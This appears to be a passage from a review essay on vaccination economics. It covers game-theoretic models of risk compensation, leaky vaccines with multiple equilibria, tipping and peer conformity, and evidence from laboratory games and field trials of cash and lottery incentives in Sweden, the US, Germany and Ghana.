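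VacSim does not give vaccination a net cost, so it cannot show whether a payment that makes that cost negative has any special effect. The agents' decisions also do not affect the disease. The risk level they read about comes from American emergency department records for 2021 and early 2022, and it does not fall when more agents accept the vaccine. The agents therefore cannot free-ride, and a free dose for one agent cannot make another less willing to pay.

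## Can cheaper vaccination leave people worse off, or a temporary payment have lasting effects?

Both can happen, but only when an assumption of the basic game fails. Most of the models above keep people's contacts fixed, and among rational people each vaccination makes the next one less attractive. If people respond to a weak vaccine by having more contacts, everyone can end up worse off, even if the vaccine is free and safe. If vaccination becomes more attractive as more people get vaccinated, a temporary payment can raise coverage permanently.

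### When a vaccine changes people's contacts

Risk compensation means taking more risks when protection makes them less dangerous. Peltzman popularised the idea in 1975 by suggesting, controversially, that car safety rules would not reduce road deaths.

In standard models, risk compensation reduces the benefit of a vaccine but cannot reverse it. Kremer explained why in 1996, using a model in which people choose how many sexual partners to have but meet them at random. People take on more partners only if each partner has become less risky. They could therefore keep the same number and be safer, so a vaccine could harm everyone only through its price or side effects.

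Talamàs and Vohra (2020), in *Free and perfectly safe but only partially effective vaccines can harm everyone*, reach the opposite result by letting people choose whom they meet. Each person in their model can have up to two partners, and both people must agree to a partnership. Once partnerships form, everyone has the same chance of catching an infection from outside, which may then spread to their partners and their partners' partners. The vaccine makes transmission less likely for everyone, and nobody decides whether to take it.

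In their worked example, a first partner is worth 40 euros (to put their units into money), a second is worth 8.80, and an infection costs 80. The chance of infection from outside is 25%. Suppose that an infected person passes the infection to a partner with a probability of 49%, and that Ann and Bob are one couple and Chloé and Dane another. Ann and Dane would each gain 8.80 euros from a partnership, but the extra risk would cost them 8.82, so they stay apart. Now a vaccine lowers the transmission probability to 48%:

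1. The extra risk costs Ann and Dane only 8.62 euros each, so they become partners.
2. Bob and Chloé lose 3.53 euros each, because infection can now reach them from the other couple.
3. A partnership between Bob and Chloé would now cost each of them 7.90 euros in extra risk, down from 8.62. A partnership adds risk only when exactly one of the two is infected, and that has become less likely because they are already linked through Ann and Dane. They become partners too.
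4. Ann and Dane lose 2.80 euros each, because the infection has another route to them.

The four people now form a ring, and all of them are worse off than before the vaccine:

| Contacts | Transmission probability | Share infected | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples, no vaccine | 49% | 34% | €12.65 |
| Couples, if nobody changed partners | 48% | 34% | €12.80 |
| Rings of four | 48% | 48% | €10.18 |
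| Rings of four, better vaccine | 40% | 44% | €13.73 |
| Rings of four, vaccine withdrawn | 49% | 49% | €9.73 |

A better vaccine leaves people better off than they were with no vaccine, even though more of them are infected, because they value the extra partner. In this example, the harmful vaccines are those that cut transmission by less than about 13%. If the transmission probability had started above 68%, no vaccine could have done harm.

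Withdrawing the vaccine would not undo the damage. The ring would remain, because anyone who dropped their second partnership would give up 8.80 euros to avoid a risk worth 8.02 euros.

The result holds only if three conditions are all met. People must start out in couples, although rings would also have been stable at 49%. The benefit of a second partner must almost exactly equal the added risk. Couples must also be unable to agree on exclusivity, since Ann and Bob would each gain 2.62 euros if both gave up their other partner.

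Talamàs and Vohra extend the model to larger groups, which suit a disease like Covid-19 better, and say the result holds even if groups of any size can rearrange their contacts. Under that rule, though, the other members of an enlarged group could all gain by dropping one person, so the enlarged groups would not be stable either. The harm seems to depend on people being unable to agree to such changes.

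Evidence is mixed on whether people take more risks when they are better protected, which is called risk compensation. Talamàs and Vohra cite a 2007 review that found it in HIV prevention when people could protect themselves in advance with little personal burden, and a 2013 study that found none in a trial of daily preventive pills. Neither finding shows whether everyone ends up worse off, which also requires contacts to spread from one group to another.

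Suppose a vaccine cuts transmission by 30% if everyone takes it, and by proportionally less at lower coverage, and that people respond to the average reduction. In the example, any coverage between about 1% and 45% would be worse than none, while full coverage would raise the value per person to 16.20 euros. A small payment for vaccination could therefore do harm that a large one would avoid. Neither payment gives people a reason to limit their contacts. People could not escape the harm by refusing the vaccine, since each person is safer with it whatever the others do.

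### Two stable levels of coverage

The earlier examples treated a vaccine with 80% efficacy as fully protecting 80% of recipients. *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) studies a leaky vaccine, which lowers each recipient's chance of infection at each exposure; θ denotes this reduction. It may only postpone infection for someone who is exposed repeatedly.

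Their disease is endemic and people vaccinate at birth. Let x be the average number of potentially infectious exposures in a lifetime. The lifetime risk of infection is then

x/(1 + x) without the vaccine, and

(1 − θ)x/(1 + (1 − θ)x) with it.

The vaccine is worth the difference between the two multiplied by the cost of an infection. This value is small when exposure is rare, because few people need protection, and when exposure is constant, because the vaccine eventually fails. It is highest when x = 1/√(1 − θ).

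Take a disease with an R0 of 16, a leaky vaccine with an efficacy of 97%, and an infection that costs 100 euros:

| Coverage | Lifetime risk, unvaccinated | Lifetime risk, vaccinated | Value of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8% | 31.0% | €62.7 |
| 20% | 92.7% | 27.7% | €65.1 |
| 70% | 85.1% | 14.7% | €70.5 |
| 86% | 72.4% | 7.3% | €65.1 |
| 90% | 63.2% | 4.9% | €58.3 |
| 97% | 0% | 0% | €0 |

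As coverage rises from zero, the risk falls faster for vaccinated people than for unvaccinated people, so the vaccine becomes more valuable. Above 70% coverage, the usual incentive to free-ride dominates.

If vaccinating has a net cost of 65 euros, vaccination coverage is stable at both 0% and 86%. When nobody else vaccinates, the vaccine is worth less than it costs. At 86%, its value equals its cost, and coverage returns to that level after a small change. A third equilibrium, at 20%, is unstable. If coverage falls slightly below it, people stop vaccinating, and if coverage rises slightly above it, more people start.

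This also explains why R0 matters. Without vaccination, x is R0 − 1. More coverage lowers x, which at first makes the vaccine more valuable only if R0 − 1 is greater than 1/√(1 − θ), or equivalently if efficacy θ is below 1 − 1/(R0 − 1)². But the vaccine can eliminate the disease only if θ > 1 − 1/R0. Both conditions can hold only when (R0 − 1)² is greater than R0, so R0 must be above about 2.62. When R0 is between 2 and 2.62, two stable levels can still exist, but only with vaccines too weak to eliminate the disease.

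The effect is negligible when R0 is just above 2.62. With an R0 of 3 and an efficacy of 70%, it occurs only if the net cost is between 29.17 and 29.22 euros. The range is 42.50 to 44.20 euros with an R0 of 5 and an efficacy of 85%, and 62.70 to 70.50 euros in the example with an R0 of 16. Augsburger and colleagues conclude that models that assume a perfect vaccine are good enough at low R0 but can be misleading at high R0.

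### Moving past the unstable point

Suppose nobody vaccinates in the example with an R0 of 16, and the government offers a reward of 70 euros. The net cost falls from 65 euros to −5, so vaccinating is a dominant strategy and coverage rises to 100%. When the reward ends, coverage falls only to 86%. The share of each generation that catches the disease drops from 94% to 16%, and it stays there without further payments.

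A payment of 3 euros could also work, since it makes the vaccine just worth having even at zero coverage. But people would at first gain less than a euro by accepting, and they would need an accurate idea of their lifetime risk. The reward doesn't depend on such a small gain or on people knowing their risk accurately. The government can stop paying once coverage is safely above 20%.

Reducing the payment gradually would be safer than stopping it abruptly at full coverage. The model assumes that parents judge the long-run risk, but by then the disease would have almost vanished. If parents looked only at current cases, so many might stop vaccinating that coverage would fall below 20% before the disease returned.

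The same mechanism makes a temporary vaccine scare more damaging than it would be with a perfect vaccine. If fear raises the net cost above 70.50 euros, the only equilibrium is zero coverage, and coverage stays at zero even after the cost returns to 65 euros.

Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary vaccination may not stop monkeypox outbreak*, find two stable outcomes for smallpox vaccines, which are about 85% effective against monkeypox (mpox). For some parameter values, the population can return to no vaccination unless the government mandates a minimum rate. A temporary reward could serve the same purpose. But the finding depends on costs that nobody has measured. The study assumes that an infection is 2.5 times as costly as the vaccine and tries ratios from 1 to 10.

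Whether a temporary payment has lasting effects also depends on how the vaccine fails. According to the 2023 paper, even a vaccine that protects some people fully and others not at all should have multiple equilibria. In the endemic model, however, such a vaccine is worth θφ times the cost of an infection, and the infection risk φ always falls as coverage rises. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, and a temporary payment has no lasting effect.

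### Paying a few to move the rest

The same problem arises in airline security. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) describes three airlines that decide whether to screen the bags they load. Each bag may carry a bomb, which may explode on another airline's plane after a transfer. Losing a plane costs 1,000 units. Screening costs 85 units for each of two airlines and 200 for the third, whose unscreened bags are the most dangerous to the others.

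If no one screens, screening is worth only 63 to each of the first two airlines and 162 to the third, so nobody starts. An airline can lose a plane only once, and screening its own bags does little good if a transferred bag is likely to destroy the plane anyway. If the third airline screens, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two, so they screen too. The expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for each of the first two and from 352 to 200 for the third.

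A payment of slightly more than 38 would persuade the third airline to start screening first. Once the others have followed, the payment could end, though the airline would then only break even, because screening is worth 200 to it and costs 200.

Heal and Kunreuther call such a shift tipping. They argue that the smallest group able to tip everyone else is also the cheapest to pay. That is true in this example, where paying the first two airlines would cost 44, but it is not always true. If screening cost the first two airlines 75 each and the third 199, paying the first two would cost 24 in total, less than the 37 needed to pay the third.

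With a perfect vaccine they find no tipping, because vaccinated people can't be infected by others and each vaccination makes the next one less useful. *The Vaccination Game* adds that an imperfect vaccine can make the decision resemble one about airline security. The leaky vaccine above is an example, because protection is worth more to people who are less likely to be infected despite it.

### Conforming to peers

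Vaccination can also become more attractive for reasons unrelated to infection. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther extend the tipping result to mutually reinforcing actions in general, including bandwagon effects. In *Conforming and Non-conforming Peer Effects in Vaccination Decisions*, Bodine-Baron, Nowak and colleagues (2013) apply the idea to people who dislike being different from their peers.

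Their model adds a reward for conformity to the endemic game with a perfect vaccine. In the simplest version, vaccinated people receive γp and unvaccinated people γ(1 − p), where γ is the strength of conformity relative to the cost of an infection. A person vaccinates if

φ(p) + γ(2p − 1) > r.

As coverage rises, the first term falls and the second grows. With an R0 of 5, r = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, coverage starting at 5% would fall to zero, whereas coverage starting at 40% would rise to about 70%.

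Slightly stronger conformity makes elimination possible. Let γ be 0.6, so that with an infection costing 100 euros and a vaccination costing 50, being vaccinated among vaccinated peers feels 60 euros better than being the only one without. Coverage can then settle at 0%, 75% or 100%. If nobody vaccinates at first, a payment of just over 30 euros makes vaccinating the best choice at every level of coverage. What happens afterwards depends on when the payment stops:

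| Coverage when the payment ends | Coverage in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | 0% |
| Between 33% and 92% | 75% |
| Above 92% | 100% |

In the last case the disease disappears, although the net cost never fell below about 20 euros. If coverage had already been 75%, a payment of just over 14 euros would have been enough. Without conformity, the government would have to keep paying the full 50 euros.

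Eliminating a disease can cost more than tolerating some illness. Vaccination and illness together cost 80 euros per person with no vaccination, 42.50 at 75% coverage, and 50 when everyone is vaccinated. These totals, like those of Bodine-Baron and colleagues, leave out the satisfaction of fitting in. Eradicating the disease everywhere would justify the extra cost if vaccination then stopped, but people who vaccinate because their peers do would continue after the disease was gone. Persuading them to stop could take another intervention.

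Conformity can also reduce vaccination. It raises the middle equilibrium only if more than half of people would vaccinate without it. For a disease with an R0 of 2 or less, voluntary coverage without conformity is always below 50%, so conformity lowers it further.

There is some evidence that peers influence vaccination decisions. Bodine-Baron and colleagues cite a study of flu vaccination at an American university that assigned students to housing at random. Housemates influenced one another's decisions, and the random assignment rules out the explanation that similar students had chosen to live together. The study establishes the direction of the effect, but not that approval is worth more than half the cost of an infection, as the example requires.

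### Which payments can end

A temporary payment has a lasting effect only if, over some range, the net benefit of vaccinating rises with coverage and goes from negative to positive. In the basic game with identical, rational people and a perfect vaccine, the benefit always falls as coverage rises, so coverage returns to its old level when the payment stops. If people learn slowly, the return just takes longer.

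With a leaky vaccine, coverage can stay high after the payment ends, but elimination cannot last. Keeping the disease out requires permanent payment, as with a perfect vaccine. Conformity can sustain elimination because social approval for vaccinating does not depend on the disease being present.

Both kinds of tipping weaken when people differ. Suppose that net costs in the leaky-vaccine example range evenly from 55 to 75 euros instead of being 65 for everyone. Some people then vaccinate even if nobody else does, their vaccinations encourage others, and coverage reaches about 76% without a payment. Augsburger and colleagues leave open whether multiple equilibria persist when costs differ, but in this example a modest spread removes the lower equilibrium, so a reward is no longer needed to move the population out of it.

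Strong conformity is more robust. In the example with γ = 0.6, the tipping points remain if costs range from 45 to 55 euros. If costs range from 0 to 100 euros, coverage always settles at about 62%, and a government that wants higher coverage has to keep paying.

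## Do people vaccinate more when they are paid?

People usually vaccinate more when they are paid, but a modest payment changes few decisions. In Sweden, offers of 20 to 24 dollars raised vaccination by 4 to 13 percentage points within a month. Offers of a similar size had no measurable effect in a German city, or among people in California who had put off their first Covid-19 vaccine. People respond to the cost of vaccinating, as the models assume, but for many that cost seems to be well above the payments offered.

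### Vaccination games in the laboratory

Laboratory games come closest to the models because the experimenter sets every cost and risk. In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) had 384 students in Hong Kong play 20 rounds in groups of eight that changed each round. Each player started a round with 80 units of experimental money and could buy a "shield" for 5 units. Players without a shield risked "turning red". The probability followed the endemic formula, so it depended on how many of the other seven had a shield.

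Lim and Zhang varied R0 and the loss from infection, which ranged from 8 to 80 units. They compared the results with an equilibrium in which everyone vaccinates with the same probability:

| R0 | Cost ratio (r) | Share vaccinating, predicted | Share vaccinating, actual | Groups reaching herd immunity, predicted | Groups reaching herd immunity, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
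| 2 | 0.13 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

Some predicted vaccination rates are above the herd immunity threshold, which is 50% for an R0 of 2 and 75% for an R0 of 4. In a group of eight, chance can easily leave too few people vaccinated, so protection is worth having even when average coverage is high.

The students responded to the cost ratio in the predicted direction, but too weakly. In the last row, someone without a shield had about a 24% risk of infection at the coverage the groups reached. Going without one cost about 20 units on average, four times the price of the shield. In the first row, a quarter of the students paid 5 units to avoid an expected loss of less than 3. People who choose with some randomness also make both mistakes, skipping a shield worth buying and buying one that isn't. The mistakes also cost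 the students little money, since only one round counted for real money and a shield cost the equivalent of about 6 US cents.

In another version, the risk of infection fell in a straight line as coverage rose, and fewer students bought shields. The real risk stays high until coverage is close to the threshold, so people still have a strong reason to vaccinate at higher coverage.

Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, studied how players react to one another in a game. 269 American students played 24 imaginary flu seasons in fixed groups of eight to ten. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and an infection cost 100 to 400, with 2 points worth 1 cent. Vaccination halved both the risk of infection and the points a player lost if infected.

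Players did free-ride, as they were 19 percentage points less likely to vaccinate if everyone else had vaccinated in the previous round than if nobody had. But they free-rode much less than rational players would. In the rounds with a low risk of infection, no one else stood to gain from vaccinating once 30% of the group had done it, yet 40% of players vaccinated on average. Players also vaccinated more after catching the flu themselves, although an infection in one round had no effect on the next. This behavior resembled that of the simulated people who learn from their own past seasons.

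Price affected vaccination less than the risk of infection did. Cutting the price by two-thirds raised the vaccination rate from 49% to 58%, whereas raising the risk from low to high increased the rate from 40% to 67%.

Neither experiment made vaccination free or paid people to accept it. Lim and Zhang kept the price at 5 units throughout and varied r only by changing the loss from infection. Their results cannot show whether coverage jumps when the net cost turns negative, as it does among rational people, or rises gradually, as it does among noisy choosers. Adding a treatment with a price of −5 units would be an easy way to test this.

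### Payment in Sweden

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known field trial. The researchers recruited 8,286 people aged 18 to 49 as Sweden opened vaccination to each age group, and offered 1,131 of them 200 kronor (about 24 dollars) each for getting a first dose within 30 days. According to official records, 71.6% of the control group got vaccinated in time, and the offer raised this share by 4.2 percentage points. Other participants listed people who would benefit from their vaccination, wrote down arguments for it, or took a quiz about vaccine safety. None of these exercises had a clear effect.

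The effect was much larger in a later trial with 5,324 people who had already had two doses. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, offered four kinds of reward for getting a booster within 30 days and then followed the vaccination records for 22 months. Without a reward, 32% of people had the booster after 30 days and 54% after 22 months. The rewards added the following:

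| Reward | Extra uptake after 30 days | Extra uptake after 22 months | Spending per extra vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 in cash value | 13.0 points | 8.6 points | $105 |
| 1% chance of $2,000 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points | $113 |
| $20 to charity | 4.7 points | 0.6 points | $1,213 |
| Choice of the three | 10.9 points | 6.8 points | $127 |

About a third of the initial effect of the $20 reward came from people who would have had the booster later anyway. The charity donation mostly brought vaccinations forward, and the control group caught up within two months.

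Each additional vaccination cost about five times the $20 payment, because most of the people who were paid would have gotten the booster anyway. In the earlier example with differing costs, each additional vaccination cost eight times the payment.

The authors think payment did less for first doses because people were already under strong pressure to get them, including travel restrictions. This fits the models, in which a burden on unvaccinated people changes the decision exactly as a payment does. Restrictions had probably already persuaded many of the people who would have got vaccinated for 24 dollars. Sweden placed no restrictions on people who skipped the booster.

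### Trials that found little or no effect

*Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations* (Chang, Jacobson and colleagues, 2021) tested payments on a more reluctant group. The 2,701 participants belonged to a public health plan for people on low incomes in Contra Costa County, California, and were still unvaccinated weeks after becoming eligible. Some were offered 10 or 50 dollars to get vaccinated within two weeks. In the comparison group, 8.8% got vaccinated within 30 days, and neither offer increased that rate, according to *Providing Financial Incentives and Behavioral Nudges to Encourage Covid-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

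The same researchers then wrote to patients in the county who were due for a booster. A reminder raised uptake from 2.65% to about 3.5%, and adding an offer of 25 dollars had no further effect. J-PAL's *February 2026 North America Newsletter* (2026) reports that in their work on flu vaccines, reminders alone had no effect, but reminders with an offer of 50 dollars raised uptake. Chang and co-authors found that uptake at 30 days rose by 0.37 percentage points, from 1.55% to 1.92%. If everyone vaccinated in that time claimed the money, each additional vaccination cost about 260 dollars.

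*Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that covered the entire German city of Ravensburg. In November 2021, the city wrote to all its adult residents about seven public vaccination events. At half of its 10,032 addresses, it also offered one randomly chosen resident 20 euros for getting vaccinated at an event, plus another 20 if more than 900 residents did so. Only 796 of the 41,548 adults in the study came. Those offered money were no more likely to come than the corresponding people at other addresses (1.7% compared with 2.0%).

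The trial is weaker evidence against payment than its size suggests. The first events had long queues and staff turned people away because they ran out of doses, at which point payment could not raise vaccination. The trial also counted only vaccinations at the city's events, so it missed anyone who went to a doctor instead.

The Swedish trials had the opposite weakness, because they recruited from a survey panel whose members were used to earning small rewards from the same company that paid the vaccination incentive. These members may notice and trust an offer that others would ignore in a letter or text message.

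### Lotteries

In 2021, several American states entered vaccinated people into lotteries with large prizes. Campos-Mercade and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with two studies reporting higher vaccination and two finding little or no effect from city and state programmes. The programmes reached everyone in a state at once, so researchers had no proper control group. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues, 2023) also reports that 62% of 3,062 people surveyed in 12 states that had offered rewards did not know about them. A prize cannot lower the net cost of vaccination for people who don't know about it, so the disappointing results may be due more to poor publicity than to the lotteries themselves.

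Randomised trials avoid both problems. The Swedish lottery worked nearly as well as a guaranteed payment of the same average value. *Effects of Lottery Incentives for Influenza Vaccination* (Moran, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller rewards on 57,579 American patients with an upcoming medical appointment. Some received only a reminder about the flu vaccine, while others were also offered 1 dollar or a scratch card worth up to 5,000 dollars. All three raised vaccination at the appointment by about 2 percentage points, with no significant difference between them. One dollar hardly changes the cost of an injection, so the reminder probably caused the whole increase.

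### Rewards in poorer countries

A few dollars are worth more to people with less money. In *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting*, Duch, Asiedu and colleagues (2023) offered unvaccinated people in rural Ghana about 3 or 10 dollars to get vaccinated. Participants spent an average of about 20 dollars a week on food. The researchers assigned each of 310 villages a video with the smaller offer, the larger offer, a standard health message or unrelated content.

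Health officials later checked the vaccination status of about half of the participants. Of those offered 3 dollars, 41% had been vaccinated, compared with 28% of those who saw the unrelated video and 26% of those offered 10 dollars. Both offers raised the share who said they would get vaccinated, by 11 percentage points for 3 dollars and 7 for 10 dollars, which is evidence against the idea that the larger offer made people suspect the vaccine was dangerous.

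Chance is a better explanation, because people in the same village tended to make the same choice, so a few unusual villages could shift a whole group's results. People offered the larger sum also lived farther from a clinic, on average 6.5 kilometres away compared with 4.7 for those offered the smaller sum. After adjustment for distance, age and other differences, the two offers combined had no statistically significant effect on verified vaccination.

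Other programmes have rewarded parents for immunising their children, which takes several visits. Trials in India have offered food and phone credit. Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite one of these trials, published by Banerjee, Duflo and others in 2010, as evidence that rewards can encourage healthy behaviour. Ibuka and colleagues cite a cash programme in Nicaragua that raised coverage of some childhood vaccines. Rewards may work especially well when the main obstacle is a long trip rather than fear, because money makes up for lost time more easily than for a perceived danger.

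Rewards also appear to help adults complete vaccinations that require several doses. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Interventions to Improve Vaccination Uptake Among Adults*, found that people offered a reward were 31% more likely to complete a course of hepatitis B vaccine. The estimate for second doses of Covid-19 vaccine was 22%, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

### Does payment signal danger or weaken other motives?

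Critics of payment mainly worry that people might take an offer of money as a sign that the vaccine is risky, which would raise its perceived cost. They also worry that payment might crowd out people's wish to protect others, so that vaccinating becomes a transaction rather than a duty. In either case, a 20-euro payment would lower the net cost by less than 20 euros, and uptake would fall if the loss of trust or goodwill outweighed the money. If these effects lasted, people would also be less willing to take later doses without payment.

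Later unpaid doses are therefore a good test. Schneider and colleagues followed 5,019 people from the first Swedish trial. Those who had been offered money for the first dose were at least as likely to take the second without payment, and the data rule out a fall in uptake of more than about half a percentage point. After the booster trial, 9.5% of the control group took a fourth dose, as did almost exactly the same share of those who had been offered rewards. That estimate is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 1.8 percentage points.

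Schneider and colleagues also surveyed the participants about half a year after the offer. They found no sign that payment had changed people's views of vaccine safety, their trust in health authorities, their sense of duty to get vaccinated, or whether they gave blood or had a flu shot. They conclude that they can reject even small harms, which they define as effects of 0.2 standard deviations. If three-quarters of people make a choice, such as having the first dose, an effect of that size is almost 9 percentage points, twice the effect of the payment. The estimates themselves are more reassuring, since nearly all of them are close to zero.

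In a separate survey of 1,001 people in Sweden, it made no difference whether participants were told that researchers or the public health agency had helped to run the programme, though who pays could still matter. In the American survey, telling people about their own state's rewards did not make them less willing to have another dose when they were asked roughly five days later.

The main evidence of a backlash comes from Contra Costa County. Among participants aged 40 and over, vaccination fell by 4.5 percentage points with the 10-dollar offer and 4.7 with the 50-dollar offer. It also fell by 4.2 points among supporters of Donald Trump who were offered 50 dollars. These analyses were exploratory, and testing enough subgroups will produce some declines by chance. A 2025 review, *The Influence of Financial Incentives on Vaccination Hesitancy*, reports that older adults elsewhere responded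 well to rewards. The Swedish results cannot rule out a backlash among people who already distrust the vaccine, because the Swedish participants were not very hesitant as a group.

Offering people money could also make others less likely to vaccinate. In Ravensburg, adults who lived with someone who had been offered money were less likely to get a booster at the advertised events (1.0%, compared with 1.3%). The whole difference arose at the first event and disappeared once Ternovski and colleagues included extra events that the city added later. They suggest that these people waited because they expected crowds of reward-seekers. In the Swedish booster trial, by contrast, the partners of people who had been offered a reward were 7 percentage points more likely to get a booster within 30 days. Couples often went together, and 30% of participants had their booster on the same day as their partner.

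### How many people a modest payment can move

A trial pays too few people to change the risk of infection. In the model with differing costs, a 24-dollar offer then adds the people whose cost of vaccinating exceeds their expected loss from infection by less than 24 dollars. The trials suggest that this group is small:

| Trial | Offer | Unvaccinated without the offer | Share of them who changed their decision |
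|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, first Covid-19 dose | $24 | 28% | 15% |
| Sweden, booster after 22 months | $20 | 46% | 19% |
| Ghana, first Covid-19 dose | $3 or $10 | 72% | 7% |
| California, first Covid-19 dose | $10 or $50 | 91% | None measurable |
| California, flu | $50 | 98% | 0.4% |

The timing of the offer probably explains much of the variation. When a vaccine is new, many people are nearly indifferent about getting it, and a small payment can persuade them. Those still unvaccinated after weeks or months tend to be more reluctant. The earlier review *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* likewise found that payment had more effect on people who said they were undecided than on those who refused, though most of its Covid-19 studies used hypothetical offers.

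The Californian results suggest that each additional dollar adds fewer people long before the offer reaches about 160 dollars, which would get everyone vaccinated if the rate in the first Swedish trial held. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas cite an online experiment with 2,461 people in which 1,000 dollars raised vaccination to only 86.9%. Duch and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as a measure of what people said they would do. If people did as they said, 13% would refuse even 1,000 dollars. That is few enough for herd immunity against a disease with an R0 of 3, but twice the share that could refuse if the disease were as contagious as measles.

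People's stated intentions don't reliably predict how they respond to money. In the Swedish booster trial, the 20-dollar offer raised uptake by 13 percentage points but had no clear effect on the share of people who said they intended to vaccinate. The charity offer raised uptake by almost 5 points even though it lowered intentions by 4. In Ghana, by contrast, intentions rose more than vaccinations did. These mismatches are a reason to be cautious about the 57-dollar incentive that Yamin and Gavious calculated from questionnaires, and about simulated agents that only rate their own willingness.

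People's intentions are an unreliable guide to whether they will vaccinate, partly because people put things off. In the booster trial, the rewards worked mainly by getting people who already intended to vaccinate to do so within the 30 days. Some of them may already have had a negative net cost of vaccinating and needed only a deadline. The models don't include such people, because in them anyone who would gain from vaccinating does so.

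For the same reason, the trials give only a rough idea of how many people have a negative net cost. About 24% of the Swedish participants offered 24 dollars still had not had a first dose after 30 days, either because their net cost was positive despite the payment or because they had not got round to it. Of the 76% who got vaccinated, some would have done so for the money even if there were no disease, while others also wanted the protection. To tell these two groups apart, researchers would have to make the same offer when the risk of infection was negligible.

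We might learn more from larger payments, but few trials have tested them. *A synthesis of economic data from randomized trials of recipient-focused interventions* (2025) found eleven trials with financial rewards. The guaranteed rewards ranged from about 1 to 40 dollars per dose, and none of the trials included a full economic evaluation.

### Why higher uptake is not the same as a smaller epidemic

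Paying everyone to vaccinate lowers the risk of infection, but a trial does not. In the earlier example with differing costs, a trial would therefore find that a 30-euro payment raises vaccination by 30 percentage points, about four times the rise from paying the whole population.

The health benefit also depends on where coverage starts. Suppose that R0 is 3, the vaccine is perfect and a payment raises coverage by 4.2 points even when everyone receives it. If coverage started at 60%, the payment would cut the share of the population infected from 12.5% to about 5%. If coverage started at 71.6%, the rate in the Swedish control group, the payment would prevent no infections because coverage would already be above the herd immunity threshold. Covid-19 vaccines are far from perfect, so the real benefit in Sweden was probably between these two results.

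A payment that only gets people vaccinated sooner doesn't raise coverage two years later, but it could prevent many infections if the outbreak peaks next month. The charity donation in Sweden looks like a failure at 22 months, but it might have been useful in a fast-moving epidemic.

Trials also rarely show whether the people who respond to money are those most likely to spread the disease, or how their decisions affect others. Ternovski and colleagues cite a review of 38 studies of rewards for Covid-19 vaccination, all of which measured only the effect on people offered the reward. To measure the effect on an epidemic, researchers would have to pay people in some towns but not in others, then compare infections among all residents. The trial in Ghana came closest to this design. It randomised whole villages and included people in the paid villages who had not been offered money, but it counted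 vaccinations rather than infections.
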